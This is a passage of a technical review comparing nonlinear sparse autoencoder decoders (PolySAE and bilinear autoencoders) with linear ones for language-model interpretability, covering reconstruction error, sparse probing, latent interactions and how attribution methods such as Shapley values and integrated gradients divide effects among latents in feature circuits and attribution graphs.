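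This also weakens the "Starbucks" example. The researchers object that a linear decoder can't distinguish the company's name from a chance co-occurrence of "star" and "coffee". But PolySAE also adds the same product term whenever the two latents have the same values, whether the text names the company or describes a café with a Michelin star. Only a difference in the code, such as a third active latent, could separate the two cases.

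### Better probes without better reconstruction

Adding products of features to the decoder mostly didn't lower the reconstruction error, as it should if a linear decoder misses important products. The researchers trained standard SAEs and PolySAEs with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active, on one layer of each of four language models, using each of the three sparsity rules. PolySAE had a higher error in 7 of the 12 comparisons, the same error in 2 and a lower error in 3, all with Matryoshka SAEs. Cross-entropy recovery differed by at most 0.003. Since a standard SAE is a special case of PolySAE, the higher errors can't come from a lack of flexibility. Either training missed better settings or the fit generalized less well to new text.

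The benefit appeared in sparse probing, which tests how well a single latent identifies a labelled concept. The F1 score rose by an average of 8.3 points across the 12 comparisons. The TopK results are below. The five-latent scores come from adding the reported gains to the single-latent scores.

| | Error: SAE / PolySAE | F1, one latent: SAE / PolySAE | F1, five latents: SAE / PolySAE |
|---|---|---|---|
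| GPT-2 Small | 0.52 / 0.55 | 67.1 / 77.9 | 82.3 / 84.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 / 0.04 | 71.2 / 77.0 | 81.4 / 86.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.23 / 0.23 | 75.9 / 81.9 | 86.1 / 88.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.59 / 1.65 | 67.7 / 68.4 | 84.6 / 77.6 |

The researchers suggest that the product terms absorb variation due to context, which leaves each latent more focused on one concept. The five-latent scores fit this explanation for the three smaller models. The standard SAE usually gained more than PolySAE from extra latents, as expected if it spreads each concept over several of them. Across all 12 comparisons, PolySAE's average advantage fell from 8.3 points with one latent to 5.5 with five. On Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the four models, the average advantage with one latent was only 3.3 points, and with TopK the standard SAE scored 7 points higher when the probe used five latents.

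Eleven of the 12 single-latent gains exceed the 3.5 points that Chanin's work suggests as a threshold for a reliable difference, although he measured only the noise in the test, not the variation between training runs. The gains are probably real, but their cause is less clear. As with Abraham's deep SAEs, the test depends only on the code, so the new decoder can help only by changing what the encoder learns in training. PolySAE also changes how the linear part is trained, through the factors C₁ and U. On GPT-2 Small, making the columns of U orthogonal raised the score from 75.0 to 77.9, about a quarter of the total gain. The comparison lacks a fair control, which would be a purely linear decoder with the same factors and orthogonality.

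*PolySAE* also reports that the distributions of latent values for different classes lie 2 to 10 times further apart than in a standard SAE. But doubling every latent and shrinking the output matrices to compensate would double this distance without changing the reconstruction, so the comparison means little unless the latents in both designs have the same scale.

### How many interactions a reader must inspect

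A standard SAE with 16,384 latents has 16,384 directions to interpret. PolySAE adds 134 million possible pairs and 733 billion possible triples. For an input with 64 active latents, the reconstruction contains 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples.

Most pairs of latents interact very weakly. The researchers took the 10,000 latents with the greatest total activation on GPT-2 Small, which form about 50 million pairs, and measured the strength of each pair by the length of its interaction vector. Only 292,361 pairs, or 0.6 per cent, had a non-negligible strength. If active pairs were typical in this respect, about 12 interactions would be worth inspecting on each input. The other 2,000 would each be small, though they could still add up.

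To test whether the interactions capture meaning or merely frequency, the researchers correlated their strength with how often the two latents are active together. The correlation was 0.06, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of a standard SAE's latents. The higher figure is expected, because the product of two sparse latents is above zero only when both are active, so their covariance largely measures co-occurrence. Interaction strength comes from the weights alone, and random weights would also show a correlation near zero. The result rules out the idea that PolySAE simply strengthens common pairs, but it doesn't show that the interactions mean anything.

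The examples are better evidence, although the researchers selected them. A latent for "genetic" and one for "mod" interact on "genetically-modified", and a latent for surgery interacts with one for transgender topics on "gender reassignment surgery". Three latents, for "-ing", the stock market and investment, interact on "Investing.com". Other pairs in the published tables are harder to understand. For example, a latent for "bound" and "ice" interacts with one for guns in a passage about a Texas gun law.

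For a larger sample, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to judge 70,000 of the 292,361 pairs. They gave it the words that most strongly activate each latent and passages in which both latents are active, and it rated from 0 to 1 how well each passage matched the concept that the pair implies. About 12 per cent of the 70,000 pairs (8,550) scored above 0.9. The researchers conclude that PolySAE adds at least that many compositional concepts to its linear dictionary.

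The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the judge never saw what the interaction adds to the reconstruction. A pair scores well if its two labels together describe the passages where both latents are active, which could easily be true of two latents that a decoder only adds. For example, "financial numbers" is a good description of passages that activate a latent for earnings and one for numbers, with or without a product term. The test lacks a control set of pairs that also occur together but have negligible interactions. A more direct check would multiply each interaction vector by the model's output matrix to see which words it promotes.

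The remaining 88 per cent are a bigger problem for a reader. If the judged pairs are typical, about 257,000 of the stronger interactions would score 0.9 or less. Some may still be partly meaningful, since this group includes scores such as 0.8. Many are probably side effects of the shared sums. Suppose "star", "planet", "coffee" and "tea" all have large weights in the same entry of p. If training sets those weights to get the interaction of "star" and "coffee" right, then "planet" and "tea" also interact along the same vector, whether or not that helps. Training would correct this side effect only if the pair occurred together often enough to affect the loss. The researchers highlight strong interactions between latents that rarely occur together, but the data constrain these interactions least. A large virtual weight between two latents that never occur together in real text has much the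 same problem.

A reader can't ignore the interactions that have no description, because the decoder uses them to compute its reconstruction. Deleting them would produce a different decoder, and measuring its error would show how much of the nonlinear part the describable interactions account for.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that PolySAE and similar work describe how latents combine in a reconstruction, but not whether they combine the same way in the model's behaviour, after the remaining layers have processed the result. PolySAE's steering experiment, which a later section covers, adds the linear directions of two latents but leaves out their interaction term.

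### Quadratic latents

Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, moved the products to the encoder. Each latent in a bilinear autoencoder is a quadratic function of the activation,

zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx,

where Wᵢ is a symmetric matrix. In the simplest case Wᵢ = wwᵀ for some direction w, and the latent is the squared dot product (w·x)². In general, zᵢ is a weighted sum of products of two entries of x. These products form the matrix X = xxᵀ, so a latent that is quadratic in x is linear in X.

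The decoder uses the same matrices to rebuild the products:

X̂ = z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + … + zₘWₘ

Training minimises ‖X̂ − X‖². For an activation with 1,024 entries, X has about a million, but the loss can be computed without forming it:

‖X̂ − X‖² = Σᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼ⟨Wᵢ, Wⱼ⟩ − 2Σᵢ zᵢ² + ‖x‖⁴

Here ⟨Wᵢ, Wⱼ⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two matrices. For latents with single directions wᵢ and wⱼ, it equals (wᵢ·wⱼ)².

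The latents have no threshold, so almost all of them are nonzero on almost every input. To make them selective, the loss penalizes each latent's density, which is low when a few inputs account for most of its activation. Multiplying a latent by a constant doesn't change its density, so the penalty causes no shrinkage. Dooms and Gauderis used it to lower the density from 0.6 to 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, without raising the reconstruction error. But when they added a TopK rule, they had to keep more than 500 latents active to get competitive reconstructions. The many small values therefore seem to matter together, and a low density doesn't imply a low L0.

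A circle shows how these latents differ from those of other designs. For x = (cos θ, sin θ), three quadratic latents reconstruct X exactly:

z₁ = (x₁² + x₂²)/√2 = 1/√2

z₂ = (x₁² − x₂²)/√2 = cos 2θ/√2

z₃ = √2·x₁x₂ = sin 2θ/√2

The latent z₁ covers the whole circle, which no latent in a linear dictionary can do. But it has the same value at every point, so it indicates that the feature is present but not where on the circle it lies, and on its own it leaves half of X unexplained. The other two latents encode the position, but they have the same values at opposite points. If the twelve months were evenly spaced around this circle, January and July would have identical codes.

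Reconstructing xxᵀ loses the sign of x: since (−x)(−x)ᵀ = xxᵀ, x and −x always have the same code. For real activations the loss is usually milder than in the circle example. The matrix xxᵀ determines x up to a single overall sign, so if m·x is always positive for some direction m, a latent of the form (m·x)(w·x) has the same sign as w·x. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* describes a latent of this kind that is positive on "for" in "for instance" and "for example", and negative on "for" elsewhere.

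This remedy isn't available for a latent with a single direction. The 2026 work presents its symmetry as an advantage, since a standard SAE needs two latents for a concept that occupies both ends of a line. But the two ends may also hold unrelated features, as in the toy models of superposition by Elhage, Hume and their co-authors. One of the first latents that Dooms and Gauderis plotted has words like "world" and "global" on one side and "believe", "think" and "feel" on the other. They suspect there is no deeper reason why the two groups share a subspace.

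The sign also matters for interventions. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) gives a small demonstration with ordinary SAE latents, matched to known features by the absolute value of their cosine similarity. The steering test always pushed the matched latent in the positive direction. One feature's latent pointed the opposite way, and the measured effect was exactly zero until the researchers restored the sign. With a latent like (w·x)², the code doesn't contain the sign, so a researcher has to get it from the activation.

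### Atomic, composite and quadratic versions

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* compares three versions, which differ in how freely they can combine a shared set of base directions w₁, w₂ and so on:

- An **atomic** latent uses a single base direction, so Wᵢ = wᵢwᵢᵀ.
- A **composite** latent is a weighted sum of a few squares, so Wᵢ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼwⱼwⱼᵀ with most of the weights cᵢⱼ equal to zero. The experiments allow 0.1 per cent of all the weights to be nonzero, about 16 per latent on average, and let training distribute them unevenly.
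- A **quadratic** latent can use every base direction.

Adding or subtracting squares produces shapes that no single half-space has. The points where (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)² equals a given constant lie on an ellipse in the plane of w₁ and w₂, and subtracting the squares instead gives a hyperbola. The combined latent's matrix is the sum or difference of the two original matrices, so a researcher can work out the latent's shape from the weights.

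The researchers describe the sum of two squares as a detector for w₁ and w₂ together, but it also responds to either one alone. An activation whose dot products with w₁ and w₂ are 3 and 0 scores 9, while one with dot products 2 and 2 scores 8. The product (w₁·x)(w₂·x) is a better detector for both, since it gives 0 for the first activation and 4 for the second. It is also quadratic, and equals a quarter of the difference between ((w₁ + w₂)·x)² and ((w₁ − w₂)·x)².

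The researchers also claim that quadratic latents are naturally sparser than linear ones. They prove that for random activations of length 1, (w·x)² exceeds a threshold τ far less often than w·x does, with a ratio of about 10⁻⁵⁶ at τ = 1/2 and 1,024 dimensions. But this applies the same threshold to a squared quantity and an unsquared one. Since (w·x)² exceeds 1/2 when w·x is above 0.71 or below −0.71, the quadratic latent is active twice as often as a linear latent with a threshold of 0.71.

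### Reconstruction and rank on Qwen 3.5

The main experiments used Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small language model from Alibaba, with 8,192 latents at every second layer. The quadratic version had the lowest reconstruction error at each layer, followed by the composite version and then the atomic version. The order was similar for Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B.

The researchers take this order as evidence that concepts occupy more dimensions than a single direction can capture. The evidence is weak because each version is a special case of the next, and more freedom should lower the error on almost any data. The quadratic version has 134 million mixing weights, a thousand times as many as the composite one. It would be stronger evidence if a composite version had a lower error than an atomic one with the same number of weights.

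The comparison with a standard SAE raises further problems. A TopK SAE reconstructs x, so the researchers converted its error to the corresponding error in xxᵀ. If x and x̂ both have length 1 and the squared error is s, the converted error is

‖xxᵀ − x̂x̂ᵀ‖² = 2s − s²/2,

so an error of 0.10 becomes 0.195. After this correction, the bilinear autoencoders had a lower error at most layers. But the TopK SAE had only 32 active latents, while the bilinear autoencoders could use small values of all 8,192. Its training also aimed at x and not at the products on which the comparison scored it. All the autoencoders trained for about 15 minutes on fewer than 20 million tokens, compared with 300 to 500 million for PolySAE, and it is hard to say how either design would rank after longer training.

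The rank of a latent's matrix is the number of dimensions the latent responds to. At layer 18, five dimensions captured most of the typical composite latent. Many composite latents had essentially one dimension, with a long tail of more complicated ones. Quadratic latents almost always had high rank. The researchers acknowledge that the low-dimensional latents result from limiting the mixing weights. This limit makes the composite version much more readable, but it also means we can't use its low ranks to infer how many dimensions the model itself uses for a concept.

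For a composite latent, a researcher can compute the three most important directions from the weights and plot activations along them. This projection is linear, so any curve or cluster in the plot was already present in the activations. Dooms and Gauderis found an off-centre circle for the first digits of years, and the later work found a latent that places "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol. Dooms and Gauderis saw nonlinear structure in roughly half of the 50 or so candidates they looked at, but they had chosen candidates whose latents interacted strongly, so it is uncertain how common such shapes are. Researchers also need text to name a shape, because the weights give the subspace but only the plotted tokens show that it relates to years or drugs.

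### A stable whole with unstable parts

A bilinear autoencoder's matrices describe it completely, including when its latents activate, so researchers can compare two such autoencoders exactly without any data. They can compare the full maps from X to X̂, or pair each latent with its best match in the other autoencoder and compare the latents individually.

When autoencoders differed only in the strength of the density penalty, their individual latents agreed by 15 to 50 per cent, but the subspace the latents span together agreed by more than 90 per cent at similar levels of sparsity. In Dooms and Gauderis's earlier experiments, autoencoders with different random seeds agreed by over 99 per cent as a whole.

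The high agreement is less surprising than it first appears. If training minimised only the reconstruction error and left the matrices unrestricted, the best solution would be a principal component analysis of the products, which finds the subspace that captures as much of them as possible. The data normally determine that subspace, but any rotation of the latents within it gives the same reconstruction. Only the density penalty and the limits on the matrices favour one set of latents over another, so different penalties can easily lead to different sets. This is a milder form of the identifiability problem from the previous section, since the subspace is normally well determined.

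Dooms and Gauderis argue that agreement between whole subspaces matters more than agreement between individual latents, because sums and rotations of quadratic latents are also quadratic and a researcher can analyse any of them. That is reasonable for questions about the whole subspace, such as whether two layers store similar information, but it doesn't help someone who wants to label a particular latent and find it again in another training run.

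Neither work tests whether the model uses any of these latents. Both leave causal interventions and steering to future work, and good reconstruction is only weak evidence that the model uses them. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested 15 linear dictionaries trained on the same model of telescope images. All of them steered the model better than random directions of the same length, but the margin varied greatly, even between random seeds, and reconstruction error didn't predict which dictionary would work best.

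### What each design keeps readable

The table compares a TopK SAE and PolySAE, each with 64 active latents, with the composite bilinear autoencoder from the Qwen experiments.

| | Standard SAE | PolySAE | Composite bilinear autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reconstructs | x | x | xxᵀ |
| Why a latent is active | One weighted sum of the entries of x passes a threshold | The same | A weighted sum of about 16 squared dot products, with no threshold |
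| What a latent adds | One fixed direction | One fixed direction, and a bend that depends on the other active latents | One fixed matrix |
| Terms on one input | 64 | 64 single latents, 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples | 8,192, most of them near zero |

PolySAE keeps each latent's fixed input direction, so the latent's value before the threshold is still a sum of contributions from earlier blocks. A bilinear autoencoder squares that sum, so each latent contains interactions between the model's own blocks, even though the dictionary has no interaction terms between latents. After 18 layers with two blocks each, for example, the residual stream is a sum of 37 vectors, counting the original token vector, and (w·x)² has 37 squares and 666 products of two different contributions.

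PolySAE's reconstruction no longer splits exactly into one term per latent, and the next section discusses how to divide an interaction between the latents involved. The reconstruction does keep its form under a later linear map M, which turns each interaction vector qᵢⱼ into Mqᵢⱼ, so a researcher can compute in advance which words a pair of latents promotes.

A bilinear autoencoder has all three properties of a linear decoder for X, but not for x. The sum X̂ splits exactly by latent, each latent always adds a multiple of the same matrix, and MX̂Mᵀ is again a sum with the same coefficients. But language models use x, and X̂ usually doesn't have the form vvᵀ for any vector v, so a researcher must choose a vector to represent X̂, including its sign, before putting the reconstruction back into the model. Similarly, if m is the vector that turns x into a word's output score, mᵀX̂m splits exactly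 by latent, but it approximates the squared score, (m·x)². Scores of 5 and −5 have the same square, so a researcher can't tell from this split whether a latent makes the word more or less likely.

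## Dividing a reconstruction and its effects among latents

When a decoder multiplies latents together, part of its output depends on pairs of latents and can't be credited to any single one. Most analyses of a model still require one number per latent, such as its contribution to the reconstruction or to the model's preference for one word over another. Assigning these numbers is called attribution. A linear decoder's formula gives each latent's share of the reconstruction directly, but when the decoder contains products, researchers have to choose a rule for dividing them among the latents. Reasonable rules can give different results, even on whether a latent raised or lowered a score.

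### A decoder with one product

Take a decoder with two latents,

x̂ = (z₁, z₂, z₁z₂),

at the code z = (2, 3), so that x̂ = (2, 3, 6). Setting latent 1 to zero leaves (0, 3, 0), a loss of (2, 0, 6). Setting latent 2 to zero instead leaves (2, 0, 0), a loss of (0, 3, 6). The two losses add up to (2, 3, 12) instead of (2, 3, 6), because each includes the whole product.

Adding the latents one at a time avoids the double counting, but the result depends on the order. If latent 1 comes first, it adds (2, 0, 0), and latent 2 then adds (0, 3, 6). In the opposite order, latent 1 gets the 6. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, averages each latent's contribution over all orders. It gives latent 1 (2, 0, 3) and latent 2 (0, 3, 3), which add up to x̂. Splitting the 6 equally is a convention, since removing either latent removes all of it.

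A linear decoder can produce the same reconstruction with a third latent that has value 6 and direction (0, 0, 1). This requires one more active latent, but the product has its own entry in the code, which a researcher can label or remove separately.

### Five attributions of one score

Suppose a later part of the model reads the reconstruction through the vector u = (1, 1, −1). The score is

f(z) = u·x̂ = z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂,

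which is −1 at the code (2, 3) and 0 when both latents are off. Five common methods divide it as follows.

| Method | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each latent alone | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Removal from the full code | −4 | −3 | −7 |
| Gradient times activation | −4 | −3 | −7 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Shapley value | −1 | 0 | −1 |

On its own, latent 1 raises the score from 0 to 2. In the full code, adding it to the other latents lowers the score from 3 to −1. Both figures are correct, because the effect of latent 1 depends on which other latents are active.

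**Gradient times activation** multiplies a latent's value by the slope of the score in that latent. The slope for latent 1 is 1 − z₂ = −2, which gives −4. This matches removal because the score is linear in each latent when the other is fixed. The two methods would differ for a squared latent. For the term z₁² at z₁ = 2, removing the latent lowers the score by 4, but the gradient method gives 4 × 2 = 8. When the score is a polynomial, the sum of the shares counts each term once per factor, so PolySAE's cubic terms would count three times. Here the linear terms add up to 5 and count once, while the product is −6 and counts twice, which gives −7.

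*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced **integrated gradients**. For each input, the method averages the output's slope along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input, then multiplies by that input's change from the baseline. On the line from (0, 0) to (2, 3), the slope for latent 1 falls from 1 to −2 and averages −0.5, so its share is −1. The slope for latent 2 averages zero, so its share is zero. Latent 2 still affects the output, but the 3 it adds alone and its half of the −6 cancel out.

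### The axioms and where they stop helping

Researchers often compare attribution methods by axioms, the properties a good method should have. Six are relevant here:

- **Completeness:** the shares add up to the difference between the score and its value at the baseline.
- **Sensitivity:** if the input differs from the baseline in only one latent and the score differs too, that latent gets a nonzero share.
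- **Dummy:** a latent that never affects the score gets zero.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function get the same shares.
- **Linearity:** the shares for a weighted sum of scores are the same weighted sum of the separate shares.
- **Symmetry:** interchangeable latents with equal values get equal shares.

All five methods satisfy the last four. Integrated gradients and Shapley values also satisfy the first two. Removal and the latent-alone method satisfy sensitivity but not completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a share.

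Gradient times activation can give no credit to a latent that affects the output, and its attributions need not sum to the change in output. Suppose a network decoder computes ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), where z is the activation of a single latent. The output rises from 0 to 1 as z goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At z = 2 the slope is zero, so the latent gets no credit, although removing it would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of z = 0 give it the full credit of 1.

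The axioms don't settle the choice between the two complete methods, integrated gradients and Shapley values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that several sets of axioms single out integrated gradients, but each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Shapley values lie outside that class because they average over many paths, each switching on the latents one at a time. The two methods agree on simple products but not on all polynomials. For the term z₁²z₂, which equals 12 at our code, integrated gradients give 8 to latent 1 and 4 to latent 2, while Shapley values give 6 to each. PolySAE's cubes contain terms of this kind.

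*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines a stricter requirement called sensitivity-n, which holds if the shares of any n inputs add up to the effect of removing those n inputs together. In our example, sensitivity-1 requires shares of −4 and −3, which add up to −7, but sensitivity-2 requires them to add up to −1. A different averaging scheme can't satisfy both requirements, because it would still give each latent only one number.

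The conflict disappears when the decoder and the score are both linear, because the slope of the score in latent i is then u·dᵢ everywhere. Averaging the slope leaves it unchanged, and removing the latent lowers the score by zᵢ(u·dᵢ) regardless of the other latents' values. All five methods therefore give the same share, and all six axioms and every version of sensitivity-n hold. *Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) extends this agreement on linear models to other methods, such as SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

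### Sparse feature circuits

Several methods for tracing circuits, the parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour, depend on this agreement to different degrees. The simplest case is a latent's direct effect on a word's output score. Ignoring the model's normalisation, this effect is zᵢ(m·dᵢ), where m is the word's output vector.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trace effects through the rest of the model as well. They write each activation as

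x = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ + ε,

where ε is the reconstruction error, and treat every latent and every error as a node in the model's computation. Nothing goes missing, because ε contains whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. In their SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small language model, that was 1 to 15 per cent of the variance.

They then choose a metric, such as the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's effect is the change in the metric when they set the node to zero or to its value on a contrasting prompt, such as "The teachers" instead of "The teacher". Measuring these effects exactly takes one run of the model per node, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) puts the number of latents at nearly 600,000. Marks and colleagues therefore use gradients to estimate all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass gives the gradient of the metric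 with respect to x, and the dot product of this gradient with dᵢ is the slope for latent i.

The estimates were accurate except in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where they were too small. Averaging the gradient over ten points, as in integrated gradients, made them much more accurate there. But researchers use the name "integrated gradients" for several procedures inside a model, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) warns that these need not satisfy the original axioms. In the two-latent example, moving both latents together from zero gives latent 1 a share of −1. Moving latent 1 alone while latent 2 stays at 3 gives −4, the same as removing it, and completeness fails.

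Marks and colleagues keep the nodes and connections with large estimated effects, then test the resulting circuit by setting everything outside it to average values. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on subject–verb agreement, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) adapts the procedure to tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt.

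They also used circuits to repair a classifier meant to distinguish professors from nurses. Gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data, so the classifier had learned to rely on gender. A person identified latents in the circuit that were unrelated to profession, and the researchers removed them. On balanced data, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent, while the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 per cent, close to chance. If the decoder had a product term, removing a gender latent would also remove anything it adds jointly with a nursing latent, and the classifier may need that joint contribution.

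### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) depends much more heavily on linear decoders. It replaces a model's MLPs with a transcoder, a sparse dictionary that predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation. In the paper's cross-layer version, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and adds a fixed direction to the MLP output at that layer and every later one.

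To analyse a prompt, they freeze the attention patterns and normalisation at the values the model used, and add the transcoder's errors back as constants. Every path between two latents that doesn't pass through a third is then linear. For a source latent s that writes at one layer, the edge to a later latent t is

A = zₛ(dₛᵀJwₜ),

where J is the linear map along the frozen paths and wₜ is the target's input direction. A source that writes to several layers has one such term for each. The edges into a latent add up to its value before the threshold, and a single backward pass from the latent gives all of them. The cost of the graph therefore grows in proportion to the number of active latents. An open-source tool, *circuit-tracer*, computes these graphs for models with trained transcoders.

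The part of an edge that runs straight through the residual stream comes from a fixed virtual weight. Using these weights, Ameisen and colleagues found that latents for saying a number that ends in 5 receive input from latents for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". The weights are fixed only if the encoder has one layer and the decoder is linear, since wₜ would change from input to input with a deeper encoder.

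In a linear dictionary, an interaction between inputs can require its own latents, as the "6 + 9" latents illustrate. On the prompt "36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku has one group of latents that responds to a first number ending in 6 and another that responds to a second number ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues show that a latent that applies a threshold to a sum of such inputs can't be active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 without also being active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The transcoder therefore needs intermediate latents for particular pairs of digits before other latents can represent the sum. When the researchers suppressed the "6 + 9" latents, the model's answers spread over a range of 5.

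A polynomial decoder could drop the "6 + 9" latents and multiply the latents for the two digits instead. The code would be shorter, but this step of the calculation would no longer have its own node, so a researcher would have to find it among the decoder's products.

### What each nonlinear decoder keeps

**An additive decoder** keeps most of this. The source's contribution becomes gₛ(zₛ) instead of zₛdₛ, so the edge is gₛ(zₛ)ᵀJwₜ. Edges still add up to the target's value before the threshold, and each equals the direct effect of removing its source. The fixed weight between two latents becomes a fixed function of zₛ. This adds little computation, because each active latent's network runs only once per token position and its output is reused for every target.

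Gradients and baselines need more care. Suppose a latent's value is an angle, with g(z) = (cos z, sin z). At a quarter turn the output is (0, 1), so the latent contributes 0 to the first entry. Gradient times activation gives −π/2 instead. Integrated gradients from z = 0 give −1, because they compare the output with (1, 0), which is another point on the circle. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) defends zero as a baseline for SAE latents, arguing that they are nonzero only when they move the activation away from its mean. That argument fails when zero is a position on a curve. The baseline then has to be the latent's "off" state, which requires the separate on-off signal that such a decoder already needs.

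**A polynomial decoder** keeps exact sums if pairs and triples of latents also count as sources. In the two-latent example, the entries are 2 for latent 1, 3 for latent 2 and −6 for the pair. These three numbers give the correct result whichever latents are removed, which two numbers could not do.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) already work with pairs in this way in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention score measures how strongly one token position should draw on another, and the model computes it by multiplying the two positions' activations. Kamath and colleagues replace each activation with its SAE reconstruction plus error, and expand the product into terms that each pair a latent at one position with a latent at the other. They list the pairs by size.

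For example, when a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sally". The largest pairs suggested that the attention heads responsible attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle latents at "Sally" from the calculation of those heads' scores, the model predicted generic names instead.

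So people can learn from lists of pairs, at least when the multiplication happens in the model and the decoder is linear. With 64 active latents at each position, the list has 4,096 pairs. If PolySAE supplied both reconstructions, each would have 43,744 terms for single latents, pairs and triples, and the attention score would have about 1.9 billion terms. Most would probably be tiny, but someone would still have to decide which to ignore.

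Polynomial decoders also have fixed weights, one for each combination of a pair of latents and a target. PolySAE's factored form makes these weights easy to compute, since 64 numbers per target determine the weights of all its pairs. It is harder to tell which weights matter. Ameisen and colleagues found that a significant proportion of even the largest positive virtual weights in their linear transcoder connected latents that never occurred together in about 150 million tokens. They reduce this interference by scaling each weight according to how strongly the two latents are active together.

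For a product term, the same correction needs statistics on three latents: the two being multiplied and the target. Suppose latents are active independently, each on one token in 256, as when 64 of 16,384 latents are active per token. In 150 million tokens, two given latents would then occur together about 2,300 times, but three would occur together only about nine times. Related latents occur together more often, but for many triples there would be too little data to separate a real connection from interference.

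A general network has no list of terms to divide among the latents. If it uses ReLU units, a researcher can freeze each one as on or off, much as Ameisen and colleagues freeze attention. This makes the whole network linear, so the contributions add up exactly, and it takes almost no computation. For example, a hidden unit that computes ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1) is on at (2, 3) and outputs 4, which splits into 2 from latent 1, 3 from latent 2 and a constant −1.

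Dividing a reconstruction among latents with the pattern of active units held fixed hides why each unit is on, and the split holds only while that pattern stays the same. This approach also doesn't work for products of latents. In z₁z₂, treating either latent as a constant credits the whole product to the other, so doing this for both counts the product twice.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values work for any differentiable network. Both satisfy the linearity axiom, so a researcher can divide the vector x̂ once and reuse the result for every target. For example, the Shapley share (2, 0, 3) has a dot product of −1 with u, as in the table of scores. With 64 active latents, integrated gradients at ten points take 640 directional derivatives of the decoder per token position. Exact Shapley values would require running the decoder on about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations of latents, but estimating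 them from 1,000 random orders takes about 64,000 runs. Neither method needs extra passes through the language model, because the frozen paths after the decoder are linear.

However, edges that add up no longer predict the effects of interventions. In a linear attribution graph, removing a source changes the target's pre-threshold value by exactly the direct edge, as long as attention is frozen and the latents in between keep their values. Latent 1 has a Shapley edge of −1, so removing it should raise the target by 1. Removing it actually raises the target by 4, and would lower the target by 2 if latent 2 were off.

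| | Additive decoder | Polynomial decoder | General network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on an output score | Exact for each latent | Exact for latents, pairs and triples | Depends on the chosen rule |
| Fixed weight between latents | A fixed curve | Fixed weights for latents, pairs and triples | None |
| Attribution graph | Exact edges that predict removal | Exact if pairs and triples are also sources | Edges can add up but don't predict removal |
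| Sparse feature circuit | Works with a suitable "off" baseline | Works | Works |
| Extra decoder work per position, 64 active latents | 64 small networks | Up to 43,680 pairs and triples | 640 derivatives or about 64,000 runs |

Sparse feature circuits are the least affected. The equation x = g(z) + ε is as exact as the linear version, and the backward pass only has to continue through the decoder to reach the latents. The gradient estimates would need to be tested again for accuracy, since Marks and colleagues checked them only with linear decoders.

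### The rest of the model is nonlinear too

A defender of nonlinear decoders can reply that even a linear decoder gives exact shares only along direct paths, because most effects pass through later MLPs and attention layers. If the analysis already has to approximate those effects, one more nonlinear step may not matter much.

This is correct for a latent's total effect on the model's output. Suppose a linear decoder passes on z₁ + z₂, and a later neuron computes ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 4). When z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 3, the neuron outputs 1. Removing either latent reduces the output to 0, so the two separate effects add up to 2. This is the same double counting as before, even though nothing in the dictionary is nonlinear. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats gradient attributions as a shortlist that researchers should check by intervening on the model.

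Researchers also choose to give up exactness when they gain something by it. Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream to find out which attention heads carry each edge. This made attributions through the MLPs nonlinear, and the researchers accept that some of these attributions may be hard to interpret or may hold only for the given prompt.

The gradient estimates of Marks and colleagues were mostly accurate for single latents, but this doesn't show that later layers are close to linear in practice, because the latents can still interact strongly. In the two-latent example, the gradient estimates match the individual removals exactly, at −4 and −3, but they sum to −7 instead of −1. Removing many nodes together, as Marks and colleagues do to test a whole circuit, detects interactions and works with any decoder.

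How much of an effect the direct paths cover depends on where the dictionary is in the model. After the last layer, only normalisation and the output matrix remain. The difference between two words' log-probabilities equals the difference between their output scores, so linear attribution of that difference is exact once the researcher fixes the normalisation factor. Near the start, almost all of the nonlinear computation is still to come, and the gradient estimates for Pythia-70M were too small there.

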